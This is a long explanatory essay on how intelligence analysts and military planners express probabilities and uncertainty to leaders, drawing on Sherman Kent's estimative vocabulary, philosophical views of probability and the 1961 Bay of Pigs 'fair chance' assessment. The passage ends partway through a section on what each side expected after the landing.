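# Communicating probabilities and uncertainty to leaders in war decisions

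## How the odds reach a leader, and where the vocabulary comes from

Governments considering a war, an air strike or a single raid ask their advisers how likely it is that an enemy will attack, that a target is where it seems to be, or that an operation will succeed. The advisers can seldom be certain, so they answer with a probability, either in words ("likely", "a good chance") or as a percentage. That answer may mean different things to an adviser and the leader who acts on it. American intelligence officers were writing about this problem by the 1960s, and much of today's vocabulary comes from them.

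### From analyst to leader

Leaders usually get the odds from two groups. Intelligence analysts estimate what is true in other countries and what foreign governments will do, while military planners estimate how their own side's operation will go. In the United States, the analysts' most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the joint judgment of the intelligence agencies. These estimates cover foreign developments and, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) pointed out, do not directly compare American capabilities and plans with foreign ones. A president who wants to know whether an attack would succeed therefore needs the planners as well, and has to combine odds from people who may never have agreed on what their terms mean.

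According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, senior policymakers, including congressional leaders, typically request a National Intelligence Estimate. A National Intelligence Officer then writes terms of reference, which set the questions and divide up the drafting, and analysts from several agencies write the text. Officials from all the agencies go through the draft together, a step they call coordination. The website OODA Loop described one estimate whose preparatory meetings began in October 2006. The coordination meetings took several days the following May, and the heads of 16 agencies approved the text on 21 June. The process took less than three weeks for the estimate on Iraq's weapons program and seventeen months for one on Iran's nuclear capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. A president may then hear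 only a briefer's spoken version or read only an aide's summary.

Meaning can be lost at any of these handovers. Officials who cannot agree on the odds can still agree on a vague phrase. A briefer may repeat a specialist's word without knowing what odds the specialist meant by it. Sherman Kent noted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that interpreters of reconnaissance photographs wrote "possible" where he would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". Anyone who repeated their words would have unintentionally understated the odds.

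The leader, who receives the estimate last, is often not an expert on its subject. In an essay collected in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), Kent counted presidents, on many occasions, among the readers with only a layman's knowledge. His colleague Abbot Smith wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that "the high-level consumer pays little heed to qualifications." Smith's example was the estimate of 19 September 1962 on Soviet arms in Cuba. Robert Kennedy remembered it as having ruled out missiles there "without reservation", but by Smith's account the estimate did not even state that the Soviets would "probably" not install them. Smith blamed Kennedy only in part, because the text was labored and its general drift was that the missiles would not come.

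### A "serious possibility"

Kent was a Yale historian who directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), an essay on his career, credits him with making American intelligence analysis a profession. His interest in the wording of odds began with an estimate about Yugoslavia, whose communist leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow. By early 1951 the neighboring Soviet satellites (Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Albania) were building up their forces. On 30 January the estimates staff began work on the estimate, the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), at the highest priority.

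The key phrase changed between drafts. The CIA's draft of 13 February said that the satellites were capable of attacking in 1951 and that the possibility "cannot be overlooked". The CIA's revised draft, a week later, called an attack "a serious possibility". Neither version gave a figure, so a reader cannot tell whether the drafters now thought an attack more likely or only wanted a firmer sentence.

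The finished estimate appeared on 20 March, and the CIA's *Yugoslavia* reproduces its conclusion in full. The conclusion set out three ways the Kremlin might be reasoning. It might expect a satellite attack to succeed without effective Western intervention, it might fear large-scale Western support for Tito and a greater risk of general war, or it might be ready for general war and attack regardless. The analysts could not determine which course Moscow would take, but they judged from the military and propaganda preparations that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

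A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said it meant about a 65 percent chance of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, the senior panel that had approved the wording. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance. This troubled Kent more than the State Department's misreading did. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in its series, and he wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing only on words.

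The difference mattered for policy because a two-in-three chance of invasion within the year, unlike a one-in-five chance, was a reason to send arms quickly. The February drafters had written that Western arms, if they arrived well before an attack, might allow Yugoslavia to hold off the satellites. By May the American, British and French governments were discussing military supplies in Washington.

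Kent's discovery did not change the next paper. On 25 April Army intelligence asked for a new estimate, arguing in the Department of the Army's *Likelihood of Satellite Attack on Yugoslavia in Spring, 1951* (1951) that May was the most favorable month for an attack. The CIA responded with *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), dated 4 May, whose distribution list began with the Office of the President. The review found that recent developments gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion, and it repeated "serious possibility" without giving odds.

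### Kent's scale, and the people who disliked it

Kent worked out a remedy with Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the Board. They started with eleven expressions and tried to give each a number, but soon decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that no reader would notice them. Then they started from the numbers instead and kept five bands between impossibility and certainty.

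| Kent's term | Chance of happening | Band | Some accepted synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% | virtually certain, highly likely |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% | likely, we believe, we estimate |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% | chances a little better (or less) than even |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% | unlikely, improbable, we doubt |
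| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% | almost impossible, highly doubtful |

Kent's bands have small gaps between them, and a chance of 15 percent falls into one, which suggests he meant the figures roughly. Terms like his are now called "words of estimative probability", after the title of his essay.

Kent kept "possible" off the scale. He reserved it for important matters that were neither certain nor impossible but on which analysts had no basis for odds. They were not to strengthen or weaken it with an adjective, so "serious possibility" broke his rule. Kent also worried about combining two expressions of probability. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" would literally mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent. No writer intends that, so Kent ruled that "likely" alone expressed the odds.

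Some colleagues liked the chart enough to pin it to their walls. Others laughed at it, and a number of fairly important people never bothered to find out what it was about. Kent called his more thoughtful opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One of the poets told him that artificial definitions only gave language a bogus precision. The poets also wanted to keep "may well" and "distinctly possible" for cases where "probably" would claim too much. Kent replied that such phrases hinted at odds the writer had no evidence to defend. The poets also argued that many readers are poets too, and will take away a general impression however carefully the writer has chosen the word. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it.

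A survey in the same issue of the CIA's journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, partly supported each side. Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put percentages on common phrases. For "probably", the analysts' most frequent answer was 75 percent, and 90 percent of them came within ten points of it. For "serious possibility", only 49 percent came that close to the most frequent answer, and replies ranged from about 25 to 95 percent. So part of Kent's vocabulary already had a shared meaning, at least among colleagues. The policy officers generally read the terms slightly lower than the analysts, but their most frequent answer for "serious possibility" was higher, at 70 percent against 60. The survey was informal, and Wark suspected that many who disliked the whole idea had not returned the form.

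Kent never got the agreed vocabulary he wanted. Foster left early, synonyms multiplied, and no drafter would tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written broke the rules. Even Smith, who sympathized with Kent, treated "probably" as a chance of about 60 percent when he summarized Kent's rules five years later, where Kent had put 75. In the 1970s the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, did adopt the scale and printed it inside the covers of its estimates (Marchio 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). The official word scales that American agencies use now descend from it.

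### The basic terms

*Likelihood* is the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen, such as the 65 percent chance Kent gave an attack on Yugoslavia.

*Analytic confidence* is how firm the basis for a likelihood is, and so how much new information might change it. Suppose two analysts each put the chance that a besieged garrison will surrender this week at 60 percent. One has months of intercepted messages and the accounts of a dozen deserters, and the other has a single rumor. One good report tomorrow could move the second analyst's figure to 20 or 90 percent. Marchio reports that American estimates since 2005 have carried a note explaining likelihood and confidence separately. Writers still confuse the two. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* picks out a sentence from an estimate on Iran that gives a confidence level but no likelihood. The sentence offers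 a judgment "with high confidence" that the country "will not be technically capable" of producing enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing if another happens or if someone takes a given action. The February draft on Yugoslavia stated one in words. It said there was no reason to think that Moscow would run a grave risk of world war solely to remove Tito, but that if Moscow accepted that risk for other reasons, it "might well begin by attacking Yugoslavia". With invented numbers, if there is a 30 percent chance that Moscow accepts the risk, a 70 percent chance that it attacks Yugoslavia if it does, and a 5 percent chance that it attacks if it does not, the overall chance of an attack is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about 25 percent. Someone who remembered only the 70 percent would overestimate the chance of an attack by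 a factor of nearly three.

A *base rate* is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. If states had massed troops on a neighbor's border thirty times and invaded in six of those cases, the base rate would be 20 percent. An analyst could start from that figure and then ask what is unusual about the present case.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and results. If a staff is well calibrated, about seventy of every hundred attacks it calls 70 percent likely take place. A single case is very weak evidence of calibration. The satellites never invaded Yugoslavia, which fits the estimate of the Board member who said 20 percent better than that of the one who said 80, but does not show that either was wrong.

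An estimate can involve doubt about a present fact, doubt about a future event, or both. Kent's essay opens with a briefer describing a newly photographed airfield. The judgment that it was "almost certainly" military concerned a present fact, and the doubt lay in what the analysts knew. Whether its owners would lengthen the runways concerned the future, and they might not have decided yet. Before a raid, the two doubts are whether the man is in the house and whether the raid will work. If there is a 60 percent chance that he is inside, and an 80 percent chance that the team will capture him if he is, the chance of a capture is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. A leader who hears only one of the two figures will overestimate the odds of a capture. Another week of watching the house may push the 60 percent toward 0 or 100, but the 80 percent depends mostly on the plan, the team and luck, and it may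 fall during the wait.

AI systems are now part of this chain because a language model can read far more reporting than any staff can and give a percentage for almost any question within minutes. The CIA has already had AI write an intelligence report. *Beacon and Warning* compared the hopes for machine prediction in 2018 to Kent's belief that analysts would soon forecast world events with scientific accuracy. His office's mixed record did not support that belief. AI systems have improved enormously since 2018, but a president still has to understand what their percentages mean.

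## Can a single war decision have a probability?

A leader might fairly ask whether a percentage means anything when it is applied to a single war decision. A planner who gives an invasion a 65 percent chance of success cannot launch it a hundred times and count the successes. Some philosophers, economists and generals have concluded that such figures are meaningless, or that they do more harm than good. The question matters in practice because an adviser who agrees with them should refuse to give odds.

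### The case against a figure

The strictest objection comes from Richard von Mises, a mathematician who held the *frequency view* of probability. On this view, a probability is the share of cases in a long series of similar events that turn out a particular way. Von Mises called such a series a collective, and he required it to meet two conditions. The share has to settle toward a fixed value as the series grows. That value also has to stay the same in any part of the series that someone picks out by a rule fixed in advance, so that no gambler can do better by betting only on, say, every third throw of a die. Throws of a die meet both conditions. *John Maynard Keynes and Ludwig von Mises on Probability* (van den Hauwe, 2011) reports that von Mises wrote that "the probability of winning a battle" had no place in his theory, because he could think of no collective to which it belonged. He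 also excluded the question of whether Germany would one day be in a war with Liberia.

Past wars are a poor substitute for the missing series. Van den Hauwe repeats an argument about economies that applies equally to wars: cases close together in time influence one another, and cases far apart are too different to count as repetitions. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 largely because of what they had lost in 1967, so the two wars are hardly independent trials, and the Crimean War resembles neither. Any estimate also depends on which group of past cases is used for comparison, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A planned landing might count as an amphibious assault, an attack by a stronger state on a weaker one, or an attempt to overthrow a government, and each group may have a different success rate.

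Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, both economists, made a less sweeping objection. In 1921 Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used war as an example of uncertainty. In his sense, roulette was not uncertain, life expectancy was slightly uncertain and the weather was moderately uncertain, but there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of "the prospect of an European war". "We simply do not know," he wrote, two and a half years before the war began. He added that people still have to act, and that they behave as if they had made a proper calculation.

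In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him chances ranging from 30 to 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama called it "50-50", and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser took "50-50" to be his estimate of the odds. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, John Kay and Mervyn King, the economists who wrote *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), interpret it as meaning only that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there.

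Even someone who thinks these figures are meaningful may worry that a leader will trust a number because it looks calculated, when it is really one person's hunch. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence in 2011, later dismissed the percentages in the bin Laden debate as "all subjective judgment anyway". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) quotes his remark as typical of the skeptics. The people who produce the figures also tend to be too sure of them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found the officials "overwhelmingly overconfident".

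### Probability as a price

Defenders of such figures reply that a probability can describe a person's belief, and so does not require repeated wars. Proponents of this *subjective view* usually measure belief through bets. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the invasion succeeds and nothing if it fails. A planner who would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for $65 gives the invasion a 65 percent chance of success.

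Such beliefs still have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose that an enemy can attack in the north or the south but not both, and that an intelligence staff puts the chances at 40 percent for the north, 30 percent for the south and 50 percent for an attack in either place. Each figure might look reasonable in its own report. But if the staff traded tickets that each paid $100 when the named attack happened, at prices matching its figures, it could be sure to lose money. It would buy a ticket on the north for $40 and one on the south for $30, and sell a ticket on an attack in either place for $50, leaving it $20 down. If an attack came, the staff would collect $100 on one of its own tickets and pay out $100 on the ticket it sold. If no attack came, no ticket would pay, so the staff would lose $20 in either case.

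Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the theorem behind it: people are open to a sure loss if, and only if, their figures break the laws of probability. An intelligence staff doesn't take bets, but inconsistent figures would still do damage. A general who added the two regional figures would prepare for a 70 percent chance of attack, while one who read the overall figure would prepare for 50 percent. Frank Ramsey, the British philosopher who worked out this approach in the 1920s, thought it absurd that a choice should "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". But a staff that gave 4 and 3 percent for the two regions and 7 percent overall would be consistent and might still be badly wrong.

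Ramsey also observed that every decision is in a sense a bet, and he showed how to infer probabilities from choices. Suppose a president rates a successful raid at 100, a failed raid at 0 and continued surveillance at 60. If the president is indifferent between raiding and watching, the implied chance of success is (60 − 0) ÷ (100 − 0), or 60 percent. A president with those values who orders the raid is treating the chance as higher than that, even if nobody has mentioned a number. In 1954 Leonard Savage, an American statistician, proved more generally that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if guided by one definite set of probabilities.

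Those conditions require that a person can rank all the options, which a president facing an unfamiliar crisis may be unable to do. Bets also fail as a measure of belief when the event would make the winnings worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who placed a bet in 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. An official who declined to bet on a nuclear war might think it quite likely but see no use for the winnings.

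The frequency view has difficulties outside war too. Von Mises said that the phrase "probability of death" had no meaning for a single person. But he defined probability only for infinite collectives, so by his definition the phrase has no meaning for a million people either, and insurers use it every day. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the argument that all events are in some way unique, depending on how one defines the reference class. An insurer quoting a price to a forty-year-old smoker has to decide which of the customer's traits to count, just as a planner has to decide what kind of landing this is. The insurer has far more cases, and they resemble one another far more closely. That is a good reason to trust the insurer's figure more, but the difference is one of degree and does not make the planner's figure meaningless.

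A leader who accepts the subjective view should still ask whose belief a figure represents and what it is based on. In his earlier work on probability, Keynes insisted that calling something probable was pointless without specifying the knowledge behind the claim. Two advisers with different information can give the same event probabilities of 40 and 70 percent without either having made a mistake.

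### Friedman's argument

Friedman, who teaches at Dartmouth College, wrote *War and Chance* to rebut the idea that probabilities are too subjective to be useful in foreign policy. One of the people he argues against is James Mattis, a general and later secretary of defense, who wrote in 2008 that it was "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome" of a military action. Friedman argues that if nobody could judge how an action will turn out, nobody could say that one plan had a better chance than another, and most arguments about policy would have no content. Critics could never call a war irrational, because the leaders who started it could always reply that they had seen a large enough chance of achieving something important enough. Yet officials recommend one plan over another all the time. In the book's theoretical chapter, *Subjective Probability and International Politics*,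 Friedman grants that a person can believe such judgments are meaningless, but argues that no foreign policy analyst could accept the consequences.

Mattis might fairly answer that he was ruling out only accurate prediction, and that a commander can prefer one plan to another without being able to foresee the result of either. That answer still supports Friedman's argument, because a commander who prefers a plan because he thinks its prospects are better is making a judgment about probability.

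It is less clear that the argument requires percentages. Calling plan A more promising than plan B only ranks them, and the ranking is the same whether their chances of success are 20 and 10 percent or 90 and 80. Keynes could have accepted such a ranking without giving a figure, since, as van den Hauwe explains, he thought that people could compare some probabilities they could not measure. But a ranking cannot justify going to war, because the leader can also reject both plans. Friedman made this point himself in a lecture at Hamilton College, where he warned that comparing options can identify the best one without showing that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. An adviser who recommends plan A over staying out must think that its chance of success is at least high enough to make the war worthwhile. The recommendation therefore implies a lower bound on that chance, something like "better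 than one in three", but not a point estimate.

Friedman supports the rest of his case with evidence, chiefly a database of nearly a million geopolitical forecasts in which exact percentages carried information. Most of that evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, whose questions had to resolve quickly. Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks, and his colleagues had argued that such tournaments were falsely presented as measuring rare catastrophes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that this had never been the aim. The case for exact percentages is therefore much stronger for forecasting whether a ceasefire will last until June than for forecasting whether a conventional war will turn nuclear.

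Friedman's demand for single figures has met resistance from people who would have to supply them. Heard (2019), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, reviewed Friedman's *War and Chance* in the agency's journal and called the demand so radical that only the most enthusiastic supporters of numbers would make it. Heard also found the book naive about how governments work. Officials seldom get to reopen a whole policy, so advisers are often asked only which of the available options is better. That explains why advisers give rankings, but it does not help a president who is deciding whether to fight at all.

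Officials are overconfident, so critics are partly right that numbers invite false trust. But writing "very likely" instead of a number doesn't make an official less overconfident, and it makes the overconfidence harder to detect. In survey experiments with more than 600 national security professionals, Friedman found that explicit probabilities made them more cautious about risking lives and resources, the opposite of what critics would expect.

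Kay and King may well be right that Obama was not stating odds when he said "50-50". But he would hardly have sent helicopters into Pakistan for a 1 percent chance of finding bin Laden, so he must have relied on some rough idea of the odds. Kay and King's better point is that a percentage can hide how little its author knows. Friedman acknowledges this problem and addresses it by separating likelihood from analytic confidence.

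### What a range adds

A range can show, within the estimate itself, how little an adviser knows. In imprecise probability, an adviser holds a set of probabilities compatible with the evidence. *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the set as a group of avatars, each with an exact opinion. An adviser who says 50 percent would buy a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens for $49 and sell it for $51. An adviser whose set runs from 30 to 70 percent would buy only below $30 and sell only above $70, and would rather not trade in between.

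A range given only by its ends leaves out part of what the adviser knows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* points out. Suppose an assault has an 80 percent chance of success if the enemy has no reserves behind the front and a 20 percent chance if it does, and the planner has no idea which is true. The range is 20 to 80 percent. If a reconnaissance flight then establishes that there are no reserves, the range narrows to 80 percent. A leader who heard only "20 to 80" would not have known that one flight could reduce the range to a single figure.

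Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, goes further and separates evidence for an outcome from evidence against it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) is about catastrophes caused by AI, but its method suits any question on which evidence is thin. For example, someone might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side in six is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so at most four could have stars, and Lohn calls 4/6 the Plausibility. Asked for a single probability, one person might go by the visible sides and say 1/3, while another might treat each hidden side as an even bet and say 5/12. Both have counted correctly but made different assumptions about the hidden sides, and someone given only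 the final figure can't tell which assumption was used.

Lohn records such a judgment as three numbers that add up to one: the certainty that the event will happen, the certainty that it will not, and ignorance. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

| Case | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
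| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts in the table would put the odds at 25 percent if asked. A leader should treat their answers very differently, because further intelligence could change the knowledgeable expert's estimate only slightly but could change the other's to almost any value.

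The method also guards against the common mistake of treating doubt about a source as evidence that its claim is false. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses a man of murder. This gives 80 percent Belief that the man is guilty, but the remaining 20 percent is not evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man. The same reasoning applies to an informant who says a fugitive is in a particular house.

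However, the calculations are sensitive to their assumptions. Lohn combines the judgments of two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives about 4 percent. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can produce strange and varied results, and that analysts have had more practice with ordinary probabilities. For a war cabinet, the questions behind the method are probably more useful than the calculations. Lohn wants leaders to keep asking for the probability, and also to ask separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and that it will not.

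Ranges also make it harder to decide. If an assault is worth launching only when its chance of success is above 50 percent, a range of 20 to 80 percent doesn't settle the matter. The philosopher Adam Elga saw a deeper problem. Suppose someone is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if war comes and wins $15 if it does not, and the second wins $15 if war comes and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single figure for the chance of war would find at least one of them worth taking. A person whose range runs from 10 to 80 percent might refuse both, because each looks bad at one end of the range, and so miss a certain profit. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not made his case. But even Bradley, who defends sets of probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, reaches largely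 negative conclusions about using them and finds decisions under such severe uncertainty "inevitably difficult". Always acting on the lowest figure in the range looks prudent but favors waiting, which can also end in disaster.

### When to withhold a figure

An adviser should not give a single figure when the range they can honestly defend is so wide that any number in it would mislead. If the adviser cannot tell whether the chance is 10 percent or 90 percent, "50 percent" is a bad answer, because the leader will take it as a considered judgment that the odds are even. Kent reserved the word "possible" for such cases. Advisers should often avoid a single figure for extreme events with no close precedent too, because no record of past forecasts supports an exact number. A single figure is also wrong when the outcome depends on a decision the leader has not yet made. The chance that a war will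 spread may be 10 percent if the president spares the enemy's capital and 50 percent if he bombs it, and the adviser should give both figures.

Some advisers withhold figures for a worse reason, to avoid blame if the figures turn out wrong. Friedman's argument suggests a way to test an adviser who says the odds of success are unknowable but still recommends the operation. Such an adviser has a lower bound in mind, and the leader can ask for it.

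A decision often requires only an upper or lower bound on the probability. If an operation is worth the risk only when its chance of success is above 60 percent, and the adviser is sure the chance is below 40, nobody needs to settle whether it is 15 or 35. An adviser who can't give even a bound can explain what would have to be true for the outcome to occur. For example, the adviser might say that an enemy army will fight on after its capital falls only if it keeps its fuel depots and its commanders stay loyal. There might be good evidence about the fuel and almost none about the commanders. The leader then knows that intelligence agencies should focus on the commanders' loyalty, and that an order given today would rely on a guess about it.

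The usual alternative to a probability is a set of scenarios. The 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia offered three without choosing among them. That was honest, but when scenarios come without odds, a leader who wants a war can plan for the most convenient one. The adviser can make this harder by ranking the scenarios, even roughly, and by naming the signs that would show which one is coming true.

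## Stating what the odds refer to: the "fair chance" assessment of 1961

An adviser who gives odds also has to say what they refer to. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wrote that a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officials who read the phrase had different ideas of what success was and of what the United States would do if the landing failed. The general who drafted it later said it meant about 30 percent, and the usual lesson drawn is that the Joint Chiefs should have used a number. That would have helped, but a percentage alone would have left the officials' differences in place.

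### The Chiefs' paper

The CIA's program against Fidel Castro began in 1960 as a plan to slip small teams of guerrillas into Cuba. Within a year it had grown into an invasion by exiles whom the agency was training in Guatemala (Bates and Rosenbloom, *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, 1998). Soon after taking office in January 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review the plan. A committee under Brigadier General David Gray heard the CIA's briefing and prepared an evaluation, which the Chiefs sent to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara on 3 February. The text is in the State Department's series Foreign Relations of the United States, as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*.

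The plan was to land about a thousand men near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast some 100 miles from the nearest Cuban army unit. The Chiefs took a favorable view of the chances of "initial military success", but thought ultimate success would depend on "a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces". Without either, the Cuban army could eventually crush the beachhead. The Chiefs knew the exiles' fighting quality only from "second and third hand reports" and wanted to send officers to inspect them. They also found parts of the supply plan highly complex. Only 18 of the 826 men in the ground force had logistic duties, and supplies would run short against even moderate, determined resistance. "Despite the shortcomings", the Chiefs concluded that timely execution of the plan had a fair chance of ultimate success, and that even a partial result could contribute to Castro's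 "eventual overthrow".

The phrase "fair chance" occurs twice in the paper, with different meanings. An annex divides the exiles' mission into three objectives: getting ashore, holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings, and joining the guerrillas in the hills if Castro's army drove them out. Gray's officers thought the force should manage the landing and the retreat, and gave "a fair chance of success" only to holding the beachhead and setting off uprisings. In the conclusions, "fair chance" refers to the plan as a whole. When investigators asked General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, in May whether "ultimate success" meant the overthrow of Castro, he said yes, according to the notes in the *Cuba, 1961-1962* volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States*. But the exiles could hold a beachhead for two weeks, install a government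 and start riots in Havana without bringing Castro down, so the two outcomes can hardly have had the same probability.

The CIA's planners were much more confident about the beachhead. A chronology from the A-Mark Foundation quotes an account of their 30 January briefing, in which they rated the likelihood of holding the area long enough to bring in a provisional government as "very high". The Chiefs may have disagreed with the CIA about the fighting, or they may have given lower odds because the objective they assessed included uprisings. Someone comparing "very high" with "fair" could not have told which explanation was right.

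It is also unclear whether the fair chance already allowed for the possibility that no uprising would come. The annex suggests that it did, because the officers gave that doubt as their reason for not being more confident. But the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, makes the fair chance conditional on significant local support developing within the first two days. The printed memorandum contains no such condition. Suppose the Chiefs meant a 30 percent chance of victory if an uprising came, the chance of an uprising was 50 percent, and the exiles could not win without one. The overall chance of victory would then have been only 15 percent.

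### Where the 30 percent comes from

The Chiefs' paper contains no percentage. The figure comes from Peter Wyden, who interviewed Gray about fifteen years after the invasion for his book *Bay of Pigs: The Untold Story* (1979). As Friedman recounts the interview, Gray said the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten, and he was still deeply troubled that he had not insisted on figures. He had meant "fair" as a warning, like a C on a test.

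This is one man's memory of an old judgment, and he had good reason to wish he had been clearer. The evidence from 1961 supports him only in part. Bates and Rosenbloom report that Gray's committee gave the Chiefs a somewhat pessimistic evaluation and that the final text softened the committee's doubts. That fits a low figure for the committee, but it is harder to believe that all the Chiefs shared it. When investigators asked General David Shoup, the Marine commandant, in May 1961 how he had understood "fair chance", he said that the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Retellings have also changed the number. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* mentions that Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* gives 25 percent. Gray probably did think in 1961 that the plan was more likely to fail than to succeed, but the exact figure is much less reliable.

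McNamara recalled taking the phrase as the warning Gray intended, but Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. On 8 February, five days after the paper's date, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him that the Defense Department and the CIA were "quite enthusiastic", according to the A-Mark Foundation's chronology. By 17 February the CIA was citing the "fair chance" in support of the invasion. Kennedy complained afterwards that the Chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". His reading was not unusual. Participants in a recent forecasting workshop put "fair chance" anywhere from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60.

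### A different landing

Gray's figure was for a landing at Trinidad, which never took place. Kennedy rejected that plan on 11 March because it would look too openly American. He wanted a quieter site, with an airstrip that the exiles' bombers could appear to be flying from. Within four days the CIA had proposed a plan known as Zapata, for a landing at the Bay of Pigs, a swampy stretch of coast about 100 miles west of Trinidad.

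The Chiefs spent about an hour on the new options, according to a *Memorandum for the Record* in Foreign Relations of the United States. They replied on 15 March that Zapata was the best of the alternatives, but that none was as likely to achieve the objective as the original plan. They also warned that the area's inaccessibility might limit support from the Cuban population, on which their February estimate had depended. McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, nevertheless thought that the Chiefs preferred Zapata, as *Ships in the Night* (Gleijeses, 1995) shows from their testimony. Kennedy understood that the Chiefs preferred the original plan and overrode them for political reasons. But he could not judge whether the landing was worth attempting just from knowing that Zapata was the best of the new sites.

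Nobody seems to have restated the odds. Lemnitzer told the investigators in May that Zapata had also had a fair chance, "but of a lower grade than Trinidad". The plan had also changed in other ways. When the investigators asked McNamara for the probability of success, he said it had changed "as the days went by" and pointed out that the force had grown from about 800 men to about 1,200 (his testimony is in another *Memorandum for the Record* in Foreign Relations of the United States). The Chiefs received the final plan two days before the landing, too late to study it themselves.

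The most serious change came on the evening before the landing, when Kennedy called off the air strikes planned for the morning of 17 April. Castro's remaining aircraft sank two supply ships that day, and the exiles surrendered on 19 April. A committee under General Maxwell Taylor investigated the failure for Kennedy. Its report, *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* (1961), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, identified a shortage of ammunition as the proximate cause.

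The defeat reveals little about whether 30 percent was a good estimate, because the estimate was for a landing at Trinidad with air strikes, and the actual landing was at the Bay of Pigs without them. Tracy Barnes, a senior CIA official, made a similar argument when he defended his colleagues against the agency's inspector general. Warner (1998), in *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair*, quotes him as writing that nobody could say how badly the CIA had misjudged Castro's strength, because the plan it had appraised included the canceled strikes. The argument was convenient for Barnes, but it was logically sound. The inspector general and Taylor's committee thought the invasion hopeless for a separate reason. They judged the force too small to hold its beachhead much longer even with control of the air.

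### What each side expected after a failed landing

Gleijeses offers an explanation of the disaster that does not depend on how anyone read the word "fair". He argues that the White House and the CIA wrongly thought they meant the same thing when they discussed the invasion. The White House believed that if the landing failed, the exiles would escape into the countryside and fight on as guerrillas. CIA officials said they believed this too, but tacitly assumed that Kennedy would send American troops before he let the exiles lose.

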